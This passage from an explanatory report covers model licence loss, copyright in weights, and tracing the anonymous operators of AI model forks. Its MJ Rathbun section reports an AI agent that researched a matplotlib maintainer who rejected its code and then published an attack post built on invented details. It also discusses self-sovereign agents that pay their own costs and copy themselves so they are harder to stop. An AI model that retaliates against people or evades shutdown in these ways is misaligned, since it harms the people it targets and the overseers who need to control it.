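Licence terms are lost even more often when developers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for code that loads any of 9,112 popular models, and confirmed it in 136,375 repositories. They judged that 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or a RAIL, only 0.4 per cent of applications kept that type of licence.

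The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must pass on the terms of an AI-specific licence even if its own code has a different one. When they used the European Commission's compatibility rules, which ignore AI-specific terms, the share fell to 3.2 per cent. Code can also load a model from Hugging Face by name without containing the weights. A programmer who publishes only that code may not have redistributed the model, and would then owe no notice under a licence like MIT. The study is therefore better evidence of how often licence labels disappear than of how often people break the law.

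A model can also be labelled with a licence but not include its text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, by the same research group, examined the files of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache or BSD, a similar licence. Only 4.2 per cent included the full licence text, and only 4.8 per cent had a copyright notice naming a rights holder. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations, seven had both the licence text and the notice. When a model did have both, the application using it kept the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75 per cent.

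In the group's next study, *Don't Trust the Label*, published in July 2026, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Among chains with a declared licence at every stage, AI-specific licences survived the step from model to application 4.2 per cent of the time, and permissive licences replaced them 77.9 per cent of the time. Of the 321 applications that declare a licence and use StarCoder, a code-writing model whose licence bans certain uses, 314 had dropped StarCoder's type of licence. These rates may not hold for obscure forks, because the study covered popular models whose makers declared their training data, and only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face have such a declaration.

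The standard licences preserve credit to the base developer when people follow them, but people mostly don't. MIT-labelled models usually have no copyright line where an investigator could find a name. A missing or altered licence is poor evidence that anybody is hiding, since well-known companies leave out licence files too.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

A licence like MIT permits things that copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright does not cover a model's weights, nobody needs that permission, and a person who ignores the licence's conditions does not infringe copyright.

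The US copyright statute requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because of that requirement, as Penn Libraries explains. Thaler had also argued that he owned the image as a work made for hire. According to Garrett Ham, the court answered that the work-made-for-hire rule transfers a human author's rights to an employer, and here there were no such rights to transfer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to the law firm Finnegan.

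Thaler named no human author, so his case does not settle what happens when people direct a machine closely. An AI developer could argue that its engineers chose the training data, the architecture and the objective, and that the weights express those choices. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes two obstacles to this argument, which are that weights are numbers rather than text in a programming language and that no programmer controls which numbers training produces.

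The fact that weights are numbers does not rule out copyright, because compiled software is also numerical and copyright protects it. The developer's lack of control over the weights' values is a more serious problem. Engineers decide how to train a model, but US copyright does not protect methods. The Supreme Court also held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone does not create a copyright, so the cost of training doesn't support the developer's claim. A US copyright claim over weights therefore looks weak, although *Feist* was not about weights.

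One alternative in European law is the separate right the EU gives to the maker of a database who invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. Weights probably do not qualify. A database is a collection of independent items, whereas a single weight means nothing without the others, and the EU's highest court has ruled that money spent on creating data does not count towards that investment. The right is also generally limited to makers based in the EU, so it might help Mistral but not Alibaba.

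In the UK, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements for its creation. This would help an AI developer claim authorship of a model's weights, if the rule covers weights. AIMultiple reports that in March 2026 the government proposed abolishing the rule, but that it stays in force unless Parliament changes the law.

The recent European judgments about weights concern a different question, whether a model contains unlawful copies of the works used to train it. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the UK High Court held in November 2025 that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" (Carpmaels & Ransford, *Getty v Stability AI*, 2026). A week later, in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, the Munich I Regional Court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. GEMA also sued the music generator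 Suno, and *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) uses the same court's preliminary ruling of July 2026 to draw lessons for companies that release models.

These judgments do not make the developer the owner of a model's weights. But under the Munich court's approach, a songwriter might be able to stop people distributing a model even if its developer could not.

Copyright covers the human-written parts of a model's repository, such as substantial code and documentation, more clearly than it covers the weights. If the account in the bookkeeping case copied those parts too, the base developer has a claim that does not depend on the weights.

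### Conditions and promises

If a court does find copyright in the weights, it then has to decide whether the broken term was a condition of the licence or only a promise. Someone who copies a work without meeting a condition has no permission and infringes copyright. If the term was only a promise, the permission remains and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

The leading US case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concerned free software for controlling model trains, published by a project that Robert Jacobsen ran. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into its own product and left out the authors' names and the notices that the licence required. The trial court treated the requirement as a promise. In 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held instead that it was a condition, because the licence gave permission "provided that" users followed its terms,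 and that phrase usually creates a condition. The appeals court added that credit can have economic value even when the software is free. The trial court still refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen had not shown evidence of harm, and the parties later settled.

The MIT and Kimi K3 licences both grant permission subject to "the following conditions", so their notice rules probably count as conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the act involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Distributing a copy without its notice meets that test, but using a lawful copy to give medical advice probably does not. A developer may therefore be able to enforce the use bans in a RAIL or in Llama's licence only as contract terms.

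European courts have also enforced open-source terms. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 Milan judgment that a company lost its BSD licence by ignoring the terms, which made its commercial distribution infringement. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* cites *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for breach of the GPL, an open-source licence. These cases, like Jacobsen's, concerned software written by people. In a case about model weights, the developer would first have to show that copyright existed in them.

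### People who never saw the licence

A developer without a copyright can still rely on contract, but a contract binds only people who agree to it. Someone who downloads Llama 4 from Meta clearly agrees to the terms by clicking to accept them. Under those terms, using or distributing any part of the model also counts as agreement. A court is unlikely to enforce that clause against a person who got a renamed copy from a stranger. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to bind users who had downloaded a program without noticing its terms.

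Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to a licence, and they can infringe it without knowing. An operator who trusted a false label could therefore still be liable if the weights are protected. The modifier cannot use a label to grant rights it never had, and Meta's licence to each user is non-transferable. As between Meta and the modifier, the modifier owns the modifications and so may be able to put an MIT licence on the changes from fine-tuning, but it cannot license Meta's original weights on other terms.

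In the US, federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that only duplicate it, so a developer without a copyright may be unable to get the same control by contract. *Permissive-Washing* also cites Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley's argument that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile. The base developer's strongest claim is usually against the modifier, who accepted the licence. If someone else operates the model and the weights have no copyright, the licence may not bind that operator.

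### Who can sue, and for what

Only the owner of a copyright, or someone with an exclusive licence to it, can sue for infringement, and generally only the parties to a contract can sue for breach of it. The injured bookkeeping customer is neither an owner nor a party. A developer whose model counts as a US work must also register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and would have to identify the human author of the weights in the application.

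A developer that won a copyright case could ask the court to stop the defendant using the model and to order copies destroyed. It could recover its losses or, if it had registered the copyright early enough, choose an award of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In a contract case it would have to prove what it had lost, which is difficult for a model it gives away. Meta can also end a user's licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the model. Any money would go to the developer, so even a complete victory would not compensate the customer for the $40,000 loss.

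The developer may also not want to enforce its licence. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, launched its Composer 2 model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that users spotted references to Kimi, and that Cursor then confirmed it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, Cursor's reported revenue was above the $20 million threshold at which the licence requires displaying Kimi's name, and Moonshot at first raised concerns about a possible violation.

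Moonshot then announced that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, 2026). Anyone who had read only the public licence would have suspected a breach, so an investigator should check with the base developer before alleging one.

### Takedown notices

A copyright owner can often get a fork removed from a website without going to court. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host can avoid liability for its users' infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and the copy, and the sender must swear to be acting for the owner. The host has little reason to investigate whether the work is protected, so a notice can succeed even when a lawsuit might fail. In March 2023, after a notice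 from Meta, GitHub took down a repository containing a script for downloading the leaked weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, although no court had ruled that Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

People whose work ended up in training data can also demand removals. Jewitt and colleagues describe Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books that was taken from a pirate library and circulated labelled as MIT-licensed. The Danish Rights Alliance forced it to be withdrawn in 2023. That claim was much simpler than a claim over model weights, because nobody doubted that the books had human authors.

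Sending a takedown notice does not reveal who the uploader is. The uploader can ignore it, lose the page and stay anonymous. An uploader who wants the page back must send a counter-notice with a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host then restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A counter-notice would be very useful to an investigator, but uploaders who want to stay hidden are the least likely to send one.

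Without filing a lawsuit, the owner can also have a federal court clerk issue a subpoena ordering the host to identify the uploader. The owner must swear to use the information only to protect copyright, and so could not properly pass on the name for a claim about bad bookkeeping. The customer's lawyer can't get such a subpoena. In any case, the host may know little more than an email address and the IP addresses used to log in.

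Each notice also covers only one copy, which the developer first has to find. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. By 2026 it had almost ten times as many.

The EU's Digital Services Act likewise requires hosts to accept notices of illegal content and normally to give the uploader reasons for a removal. The person who complains does not automatically learn the uploader's name under this law either.

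### The false MIT label in the bookkeeping case

The unnamed account's owner broke the original licence by reposting the model without attribution. If the owner accepted the terms when downloading the model, the base developer has a contract claim and may also have a copyright claim. If the operator is a different person, they may have relied on the MIT label in good faith. Their use could still infringe copyright, but only if copyright covers the weights and the original licence doesn't already permit the use.

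The customer's lawyer cannot enforce the licence, but the breach may still help identify who published the copy. The base developer has its own reasons to object to an uncredited copy and may have a record of who downloaded the original. If the account included the full MIT text, the copyright line may contain a name or a pseudonym that the publisher uses elsewhere.

The lawyer should save the reposted weights, the model card and the other files before contacting the developer. A takedown would remove the public copy that an expert needs to compare with the original. It would also warn the operator, who could keep running the service from their own copy.

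### Whether licences should require a name

A developer could add a licence term that helps identify the operator. The term could permit use only by people who register with the developer, or only by services that show customers the name of a responsible person. A business that already trades under its own name could comply easily. An operator who failed to register would be in breach from the first day, so the developer could act before anyone was harmed. Web hosts and payment companies could also check for a registration before accepting a service as a customer.

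Jewitt and colleagues advise using contracts or controlled access as well as a licence when rights holders need people to comply, because licence labels so rarely survive. The argument for use bans is that a developer who can foresee a harmful use can refuse permission for it, and then has grounds to act against anyone who uses the model that way.

Open-source advocates object to both kinds of condition. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition rules out licences that discriminate against people or fields of work. *The Llama 4 Herd* reports that the Initiative does not consider Meta's Llama licences open source, because of their restrictions. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling Kimi K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

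Contributors to Debian, a free operating system, have an informal "dissident test" for licences. A licence fails if a dissident under a repressive government could not share modified software with friends without revealing who made the changes. Mandatory registration would fail this test. Requiring only businesses to register would protect the dissident, but it would still treat some users differently from others.

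Such conditions are also hard to write clearly. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked an open-source mailing list about Kimi K2's display rule. ("Badgeware" is software whose licence makes users display its maker's name or logo.) In reply, Duan (2025) wondered whether the rule would cover someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset for training a different model. Duan also didn't see how to count monthly users when the licence allows sublicensing. A registration rule would raise similar questions, such as whether the operator of a bookkeeping service is the company that sells it, the contractor who set it up or the firm that hosts the model.

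A stronger objection is that a registration rule is hard to enforce. Somebody who wants to stay anonymous can ignore it, and an honest operator may never see it if a modifier has replaced the licence. To enforce the rule, the developer would need a defendant to sue and a court that accepts its rights in the weights. Controlling who can download the weights works better, but only until one person reposts the files. The rule also covers only the models whose developers adopt it. As long as other developers release capable models under MIT or Apache licences, an operator can run one of those without registering or breaking any licence.

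## Finding the person who runs a fork

A fork's weights and licence rarely contain the operator's name, so the customer's lawyer has to go to the operator's suppliers. An online bookkeeping business needs a server, a web address and a way to collect its fees. Each of these usually comes from a company that keeps records of who ordered it and who paid.

### Where an operator leaves records

The customer may find the LLC's name in invoices, emails or the terms of service, and can usually find the merchant's name on a card statement. EU law requires online businesses established in the EU to publish their name, address and contact details. Anyone can look up which registrar sold a web address, and often which company hosts the server.

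The companies behind these accounts differ in how much they check.

| Company | What it usually checks | Main route to its records | Where the check is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web host | Email address and payment method | Subpoena or regulator's demand | The operator owns the server |
| Model provider | Email address, payment method and sometimes a phone number | Subpoena or regulator's demand | The operator runs open weights |
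| Domain registrar | That an email address or phone number works | Written request, then subpoena | The service uses an address on someone else's site |
| Code or model repository | Email address | Subpoena, including the special one for copyright owners | The operator has published nothing |
| Payment processor or bank | Legal name, address, taxpayer number and identity of whoever opens the account | Subpoena, or a tax or financial regulator's demand | Customers pay in cryptocurrency |
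| Crypto exchange | Legal name and identity document | Subpoena, or a tax or financial regulator's demand | The operator never uses an exchange |
| App store | Legal name and address, plus a business number for organisations | Seller details on the store's EU pages, then subpoena | The service runs only on a website |

The payment processor is normally the best place to start. It has to identify its customers to satisfy the bank and card networks it works with, and it has to know where to send the money. A web host may have only an email address and a card number, but the bank that issued the card should have identified its holder, so a second subpoena, to that bank, may produce the name. An operator who keeps the server at home has no web host, but their internet provider has a subscriber's name and address.

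Domain registrars used to publish their customers' details, but since 2018 most have hidden individuals' details because of EU privacy law. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity now requires member states to make registrars collect each domain holder's name, email address and phone number and have procedures for verifying them. Registrars must reply to legitimate requests for this data within 72 hours, though the reply can be a refusal.

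Model providers have begun to ask some customers for identity documents. From 8 July 2026, Anthropic may require a passport or driving licence and a selfie, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The company said the requirement would apply to a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned.

A verified name can still be wrong if the person running the fork used a stolen identity or paid someone else to open the account. The lawyer should compare the names, addresses and login locations that different companies have on file, because keeping a false identity consistent across several companies is harder than getting it past one.

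### Making a company name its customer

In the US, a private claimant usually has to file a lawsuit before demanding records. If the operator is unknown, many courts let the claimant sue a "John Doe" and ask for early permission to subpoena the companies that may know the name. If the lawsuit is over something the operator published, courts often want evidence that the claim has merit before they remove the speaker's anonymity.

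The bookkeeping claim probably belongs in a state court. Federal courts hear ordinary contract and negligence disputes between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake, and the customer lost $40,000. Nearly all states have adopted a common procedure for subpoenas to companies in other states, so the lawyer can usually still subpoena a processor elsewhere in the country.

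The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, generally prevents email and cloud companies from giving private litigants the contents of a customer's messages or files, even in response to the subpoena, but allows them to hand over account records. The lawyer could find out from the hosting company who rents the server, but would then have to demand the model files from that person.

Government agencies have wider powers. An agency with subpoena power can obtain a customer's name, address, login records and the card or bank account used to pay the bill, often without going to a judge. Investigators normally need a warrant to read the contents of the account. A government request can also require a provider to preserve its records for 90 days while the agency seeks an order. A private lawyer's letter usually can't require this, but it is still worth sending at once because companies routinely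 delete old login records.

English courts can make a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1974 case, which requires a company mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. The applicant normally pays the company's costs. EU countries have no common procedure for this in ordinary civil claims, so a claimant there depends on national law. In criminal cases, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has since August 2026 let authorities order a provider in another member state to produce data, normally within ten days.

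A claimant with a case outside the US can ask a US federal court to order a US company to provide evidence. But an American lawyer who needs records from a foreign host often has to go through the host country's courts, which can take months. With $40,000 at stake, the claimant may give up because of the cost, even if the law would allow the search to continue.

### Customer-identification rules for cloud and crypto

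US banks must verify their customers' identities, but cloud companies have no such general duty. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, the rule would require US providers of rented computing to keep track of all their customers' identities and verify those of foreign customers. Providers would also have to make sure their foreign resellers ran identity checks, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

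The proposal grew out of a 2021 executive order and part of a 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer".) Even if it took effect as written, the rule would not require a host to verify the identity of an American who rents a server to run a bookkeeping service.

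The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law for online businesses, doesn't require ordinary cloud hosts to verify their customers either. It imposes that kind of duty on larger online marketplaces, including app stores. They must collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before letting the trader sell to EU consumers, and make reasonable efforts to check them.

Both the US and the EU regulate crypto payments more closely than cloud computing, mainly at the exchanges where people convert coins into ordinary money. US exchanges must register with the Treasury and verify customers' identities. For transfers of $3,000 or more, they must also pass the sender's details to the next institution. Since the end of 2024, crypto companies in the EU have had to include both parties' details when they send transfers of any amount to each other. If a customer moves more than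 €1,000 to or from a self-hosted wallet (one that no company manages), the exchange must check that the wallet belongs to the customer. From July 2027, the EU bans crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts.

Two people can still pay each other from self-hosted wallets without any company checking who they are. This is a problem for regulators of stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires stablecoin issuers to identify their account holders. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) notes that a coin may go through several wallets and intermediaries before anyone tries to redeem it for dollars. In August 2026 federal regulators were still working out how the identification rules should apply at those intermediate steps.

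An investigator can sometimes identify the owner of an anonymous wallet. Every transfer on most blockchains is public, so the investigator can follow the coins to an exchange and subpoena it. How well this works depends on whether the operator ever needs to exchange the coins for ordinary money.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, tried to find the operator of an AI agent without using any of these legal powers. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the code is involved. The agent, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change, and Shambaugh had rejected it.

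On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent had searched for his past work and personal information, and that it presented invented details as fact. He writes that no central actor could shut such agents down, because they run on free software on people's own computers. GitHub hosted the agent's code and website and could have removed both, but the agent would have kept running.

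The operator seems to have used OpenClaw itself, so this was not necessarily a fork, but tracing a fork's operator would involve the same steps.

Shambaugh first reconstructed the agent's public activity from GitHub data, using a method that Robert Lehmann had sent him. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that a program did the work, but it doesn't show who started the program or whether they had ordered the attack. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone, but he concluded that the pattern mostly reflected the habits of the US users the agent was answering.

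In The Shamblog, he then asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished. To keep out impostors, he asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test is useful for any investigator who receives an anonymous claim, since only someone with access to the accounts can pass it.

Six days after the attack, a person came forward anonymously in a statement on the agent's blog. Their ability to post there is good evidence that they controlled the agent. According to The Shamblog, they had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They had switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

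The operator said they had rarely sent the agent more than five to ten words at a time. When it reported comments on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for another six days.

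The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down". The agent had already published a copy that matched except for several missing lines at the end. The match adds little evidence, since the operator controlled both sources.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had written it while pretending to be an AI. These figures are his personal judgement. He had no logs beyond the GitHub activity, and warned that the operator's whole account might be invented.

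Better evidence of who ran the agent may no longer exist. According to a notice on the agent's GitHub profile, quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator had deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account to preserve a public record. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

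Shambaugh had called the agent "untraceable" before the operator came forward, but his posts describe no attempt to get a court order. He later found clues to the operator's location and demographic group and kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. GitHub, the server host and each of the model providers probably had account records, and some would have had payment details. Using several providers limited what each one knew about the agent's behaviour, but it also gave an investigator more companies to subpoena. The case shows that an operator can stay anonymous when nobody compels these companies to disclose anything, but it doesn't show that nobody could have found the operator.

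### Attaching an identity to a running agent

Shambaugh called for rules that would make agents identifiable and their owners traceable. Several groups are designing systems that could do this, mostly with digital signatures. Someone signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message was signed with that private key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature leads to a person only if a trustworthy organisation has recorded whose key it is.

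The simplest system gives each agent an identifier, usually issued by the organisation that runs the agent or by its login provider. A website checks the signature on a request to learn which agent sent it. Several working groups discussed such systems at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from the meeting that engineers have not always distinguished between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The difference matters for tracing because an identifier shared by every copy of OpenClaw would not show who operates a particular copy.

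Identifying the right copy may still not lead to anyone responsible for it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry in which every agent's entry names at least one identified legal person (a human or an organisation). The entry would also link to legal terms that software could evaluate each time the agent acted. Before dealing with an agent, a counterparty would check that it was registered and authorised to make the transaction. Revoking that authority would act as a "legal kill switch".

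With signed delegation, the principal issues the credential. For example, a company could sign a statement that an agent's key may spend up to $200 on office supplies before Friday. The agent signs its order with that key, and the seller checks both signatures and the limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses such mandates, according to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026). The user either confirms each purchase or approves rules in advance, which is meant to leave a record that nobody can later deny. However, Flanagan notes that a seller can verify an agent's authority without learning who gave it. An investigator might therefore still have to ask the company that issued the user's key.

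The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of 20-character codes that identify companies and other organisations in financial transactions. Accredited issuers check each applicant against sources such as company registers. GLEIF proposes adding "Agent Mandate Credentials" to a digitally signed version of the code. A bank could then check which organisation an AI agent was acting for and what that organisation had authorised it to do.

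GLEIF is recommending an extension of its own system, but it acknowledges that a system could struggle to keep up with agents if an outside body has to approve each credential. Agents may work in groups and exist only briefly, so their owners may need to issue and cancel credentials constantly. Another difficulty is that the codes identify organisations rather than the people behind them.

A self-hosted fork may have none of these credentials, because the model and the agent framework can run without them. An operator can leave the agent off the registry, sign no delegation and never apply for a company code. The operator can also create their own identifier, which would let a website recognise the agent on later visits but would not reveal who ran it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their framework as one of the limits of their proposal.

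### Refusing agents that have no identity

Supporters of these systems reasonably reply that a fork needs other people's services to do business. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. An unregistered fork could still produce text on its operator's computer, but it could not hold a bank account or buy anything from a company that enforced the rule. Payment networks have already built some of what this would require. According to GLEIF, Visa and Mastercard have been processing payments started by AI agents since December 2025.

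This approach should work best with banks, which already have to turn away customers they cannot identify. It is harder for websites, which first have to recognise that a visitor is an agent, because software that uses a person's ordinary account can look like that person. Refusing an agent one service also doesn't stop it from acting elsewhere. Matplotlib kept out MJ Rathbun's code by insisting on human involvement, but the agent published its attack on another site.

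Such a rule might never affect the bookkeeping service. A human could open its bank and payment processor accounts in the usual way, and those companies might not know that an AI did the bookkeeping. That would defeat the purpose of an agent registry, but the customer's lawyer would still have a human name to start from.

### The privacy objection

Flanagan's main concern is that identifiers could let services link everything a person does through their agents. A person might use an agent to manage a medical condition, look for affordable housing or find work without telling their current clients. A record of the agent's instructions could reveal more than a browsing history, because it might show what the person wanted, what they could afford and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Flanagan stresses that software can be identified as an agent without identifying its user, but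 the information exchanged to establish trust could make it possible to identify the user too.

Identity checks also create stores of personal data that thieves can steal. Geudens makes this argument in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, citing a breach in Flanders, reported in November 2026, that exposed data on about 1.2 million people. The attacker had reached a server belonging to a contractor for municipal recycling centres, so the breach is evidence about large stores of personal data in general rather than about identity checks at banks. But the argument matters for tracing as well as for privacy, because criminals can use stolen identities to open accounts in other people's names.

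As a compromise, a trusted company could keep the operator's name and give each website a different identifier for the same agent. Websites could not easily combine their records, and a court could order the company to disclose the name if the agent caused harm. But the company would hold the kind of database that worries Geudens. A narrower rule could require identification only for agents that take payments or make contracts. It would cover the bookkeeping service and spare most private users, but it would not have covered MJ Rathbun.

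### Who opened the bookkeeping service's accounts

The bookkeeping operator has probably left a usable trail, because the service charges customers and runs through an LLC. The lawyer can sue the LLC under its own name and then subpoena its suppliers. If customers pay by card, the processor should know which bank account receives the $900 a month. The bank holding the $3,000 should have identified whoever opened that account.

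The lawyer can also look for whoever pays the service's bills, which come to $650 a month. Each supplier has a record of the card or account that pays it. If somebody's personal card pays the web host, the lawyer has found a person who at least knows something about the business.

The lawyer can also investigate the account that reposted the model by comparing the model-sharing site's records of it with the web host's records. A shared email address would be strong evidence that the modifier and the operator are the same person. A shared IP address would be weaker evidence, because many people can use one connection. If nothing matches, they could still be the same person using different accounts.

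The search would be much harder if customers paid in cryptocurrency to a self-hosted wallet and the model ran on the operator's own computer. There would be no payment processor or web host to subpoena, and at $900 a month the payments would normally fall below the $3,000 threshold in the US transfer rule. The domain registrar and the internet provider might still have the operator's name, and so would any exchange where they converted the coins into dollars.

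The person who opened the accounts may be an employee, a contractor or someone paid to lend their name. The lawyer should therefore ask them under oath who told them to open the accounts, who else has the passwords and where the money goes.

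## Checking whether a fork can pay its own costs

The person who opened a fork's accounts may be a stand-in or may have lost interest long ago, but the service's finances can show whether anyone still supports it. If it costs more to run than it earns, a sponsor has to make up the difference, and that sponsor leaves payment records and can stop the service by no longer paying. A service that covers its own costs could keep running after everyone who set it up has died or left. But it may also have an attentive owner, as most profitable businesses do, so breaking even is not evidence that nobody is in charge.

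### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can obtain and spend the resources it needs to keep running, and can plan and act online, without ongoing human participation. Such an agent funds itself if

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is the fork's expected revenue over some period, such as a month. C_inf is the cost of running the model (inference). The other cost terms cover outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts.

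Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts, servers and money. At level 2, the agent pays its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account, so closing that account can stop it however much money it has. A level 3 agent can also continue through copies of itself, which would be harder to stop if they were on many hosts. At level 4, the agent can change its own methods and code when conditions change.

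### The bookkeeping service's margin

In the bookkeeping case, suppose nine customers each pay $100 a month. The service might spend $650 a month: $300 on inference, $120 on accounting software and other tools, $130 on hosting, $30 on card fees and $70 on work the agent has to redo. It then meets the condition with $250 to spare.

The margin is thin. A 10 per cent price cut that attracted no new customers would reduce the surplus to $160, and a 28 per cent cut would eliminate it. Refunding one customer three months' fees would turn that month's surplus into a $50 loss. If three customers left and costs stayed the same, the service would lose $50 every month. The LLC's $3,000 could cover that loss for five years, so a service that loses money may have no current sponsor and be running on money somebody put in years ago.

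The formula has no separate terms for advertising, tax or damages, and none for human work, because the agent is supposed to need no help. Suppose the operator spends ten hours a month checking the accounts, and a bookkeeper would charge $25 an hour. That unpaid labour is worth $250 a month and accounts for the whole surplus. The operator is then also a sponsor, although this support does not appear in any payment record.

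The injured customer's $40,000 loss equals 160 months of surplus, or more than 13 years. Even if the LLC paid its $3,000 first, covering the rest would take 148 months. One error of this size every 160 months would use up the entire surplus. A fork can therefore meet the break-even condition every month and still be unable to compensate the people it harms.

### Paid freelance work

Whether a fork could cover its costs depends on what agents can sell. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and include animation, architecture and data analysis. The freelancers charged an average of $632.60 and a median of $200 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Trained reviewers compare each agent's work with the freelancer's.

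Scores have risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects when the index launched in late 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Anthropic published a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 20.8 per cent.

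These scores measure accepted work, but an agent also has to pay for its failed attempts. If it is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, its average income per attempt is its success rate times the average price. For Fable 5, that is about $100 (0.158 × $632.60). The testers let it spend up to $150 on each project, so an attempt that reached the limit would lose money on average. For Fable 5.2, the average income is about $261, which could leave a profit if its attempts cost less than that. At the median project price of $200, it would earn only about $83 per attempt.

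The index also supplies the agent with a client and a finished brief, and it excludes projects that involve talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on tests like this would not show that AI can automate a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

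An unattended service would also have to judge its own work before sending it out. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI agent as the judge, the agent accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers had accepted 6.25 per cent. A business that relied on such a judge would deliver a lot of work that customers would reject, and refunds would reduce its revenue.

### Real businesses run by agents

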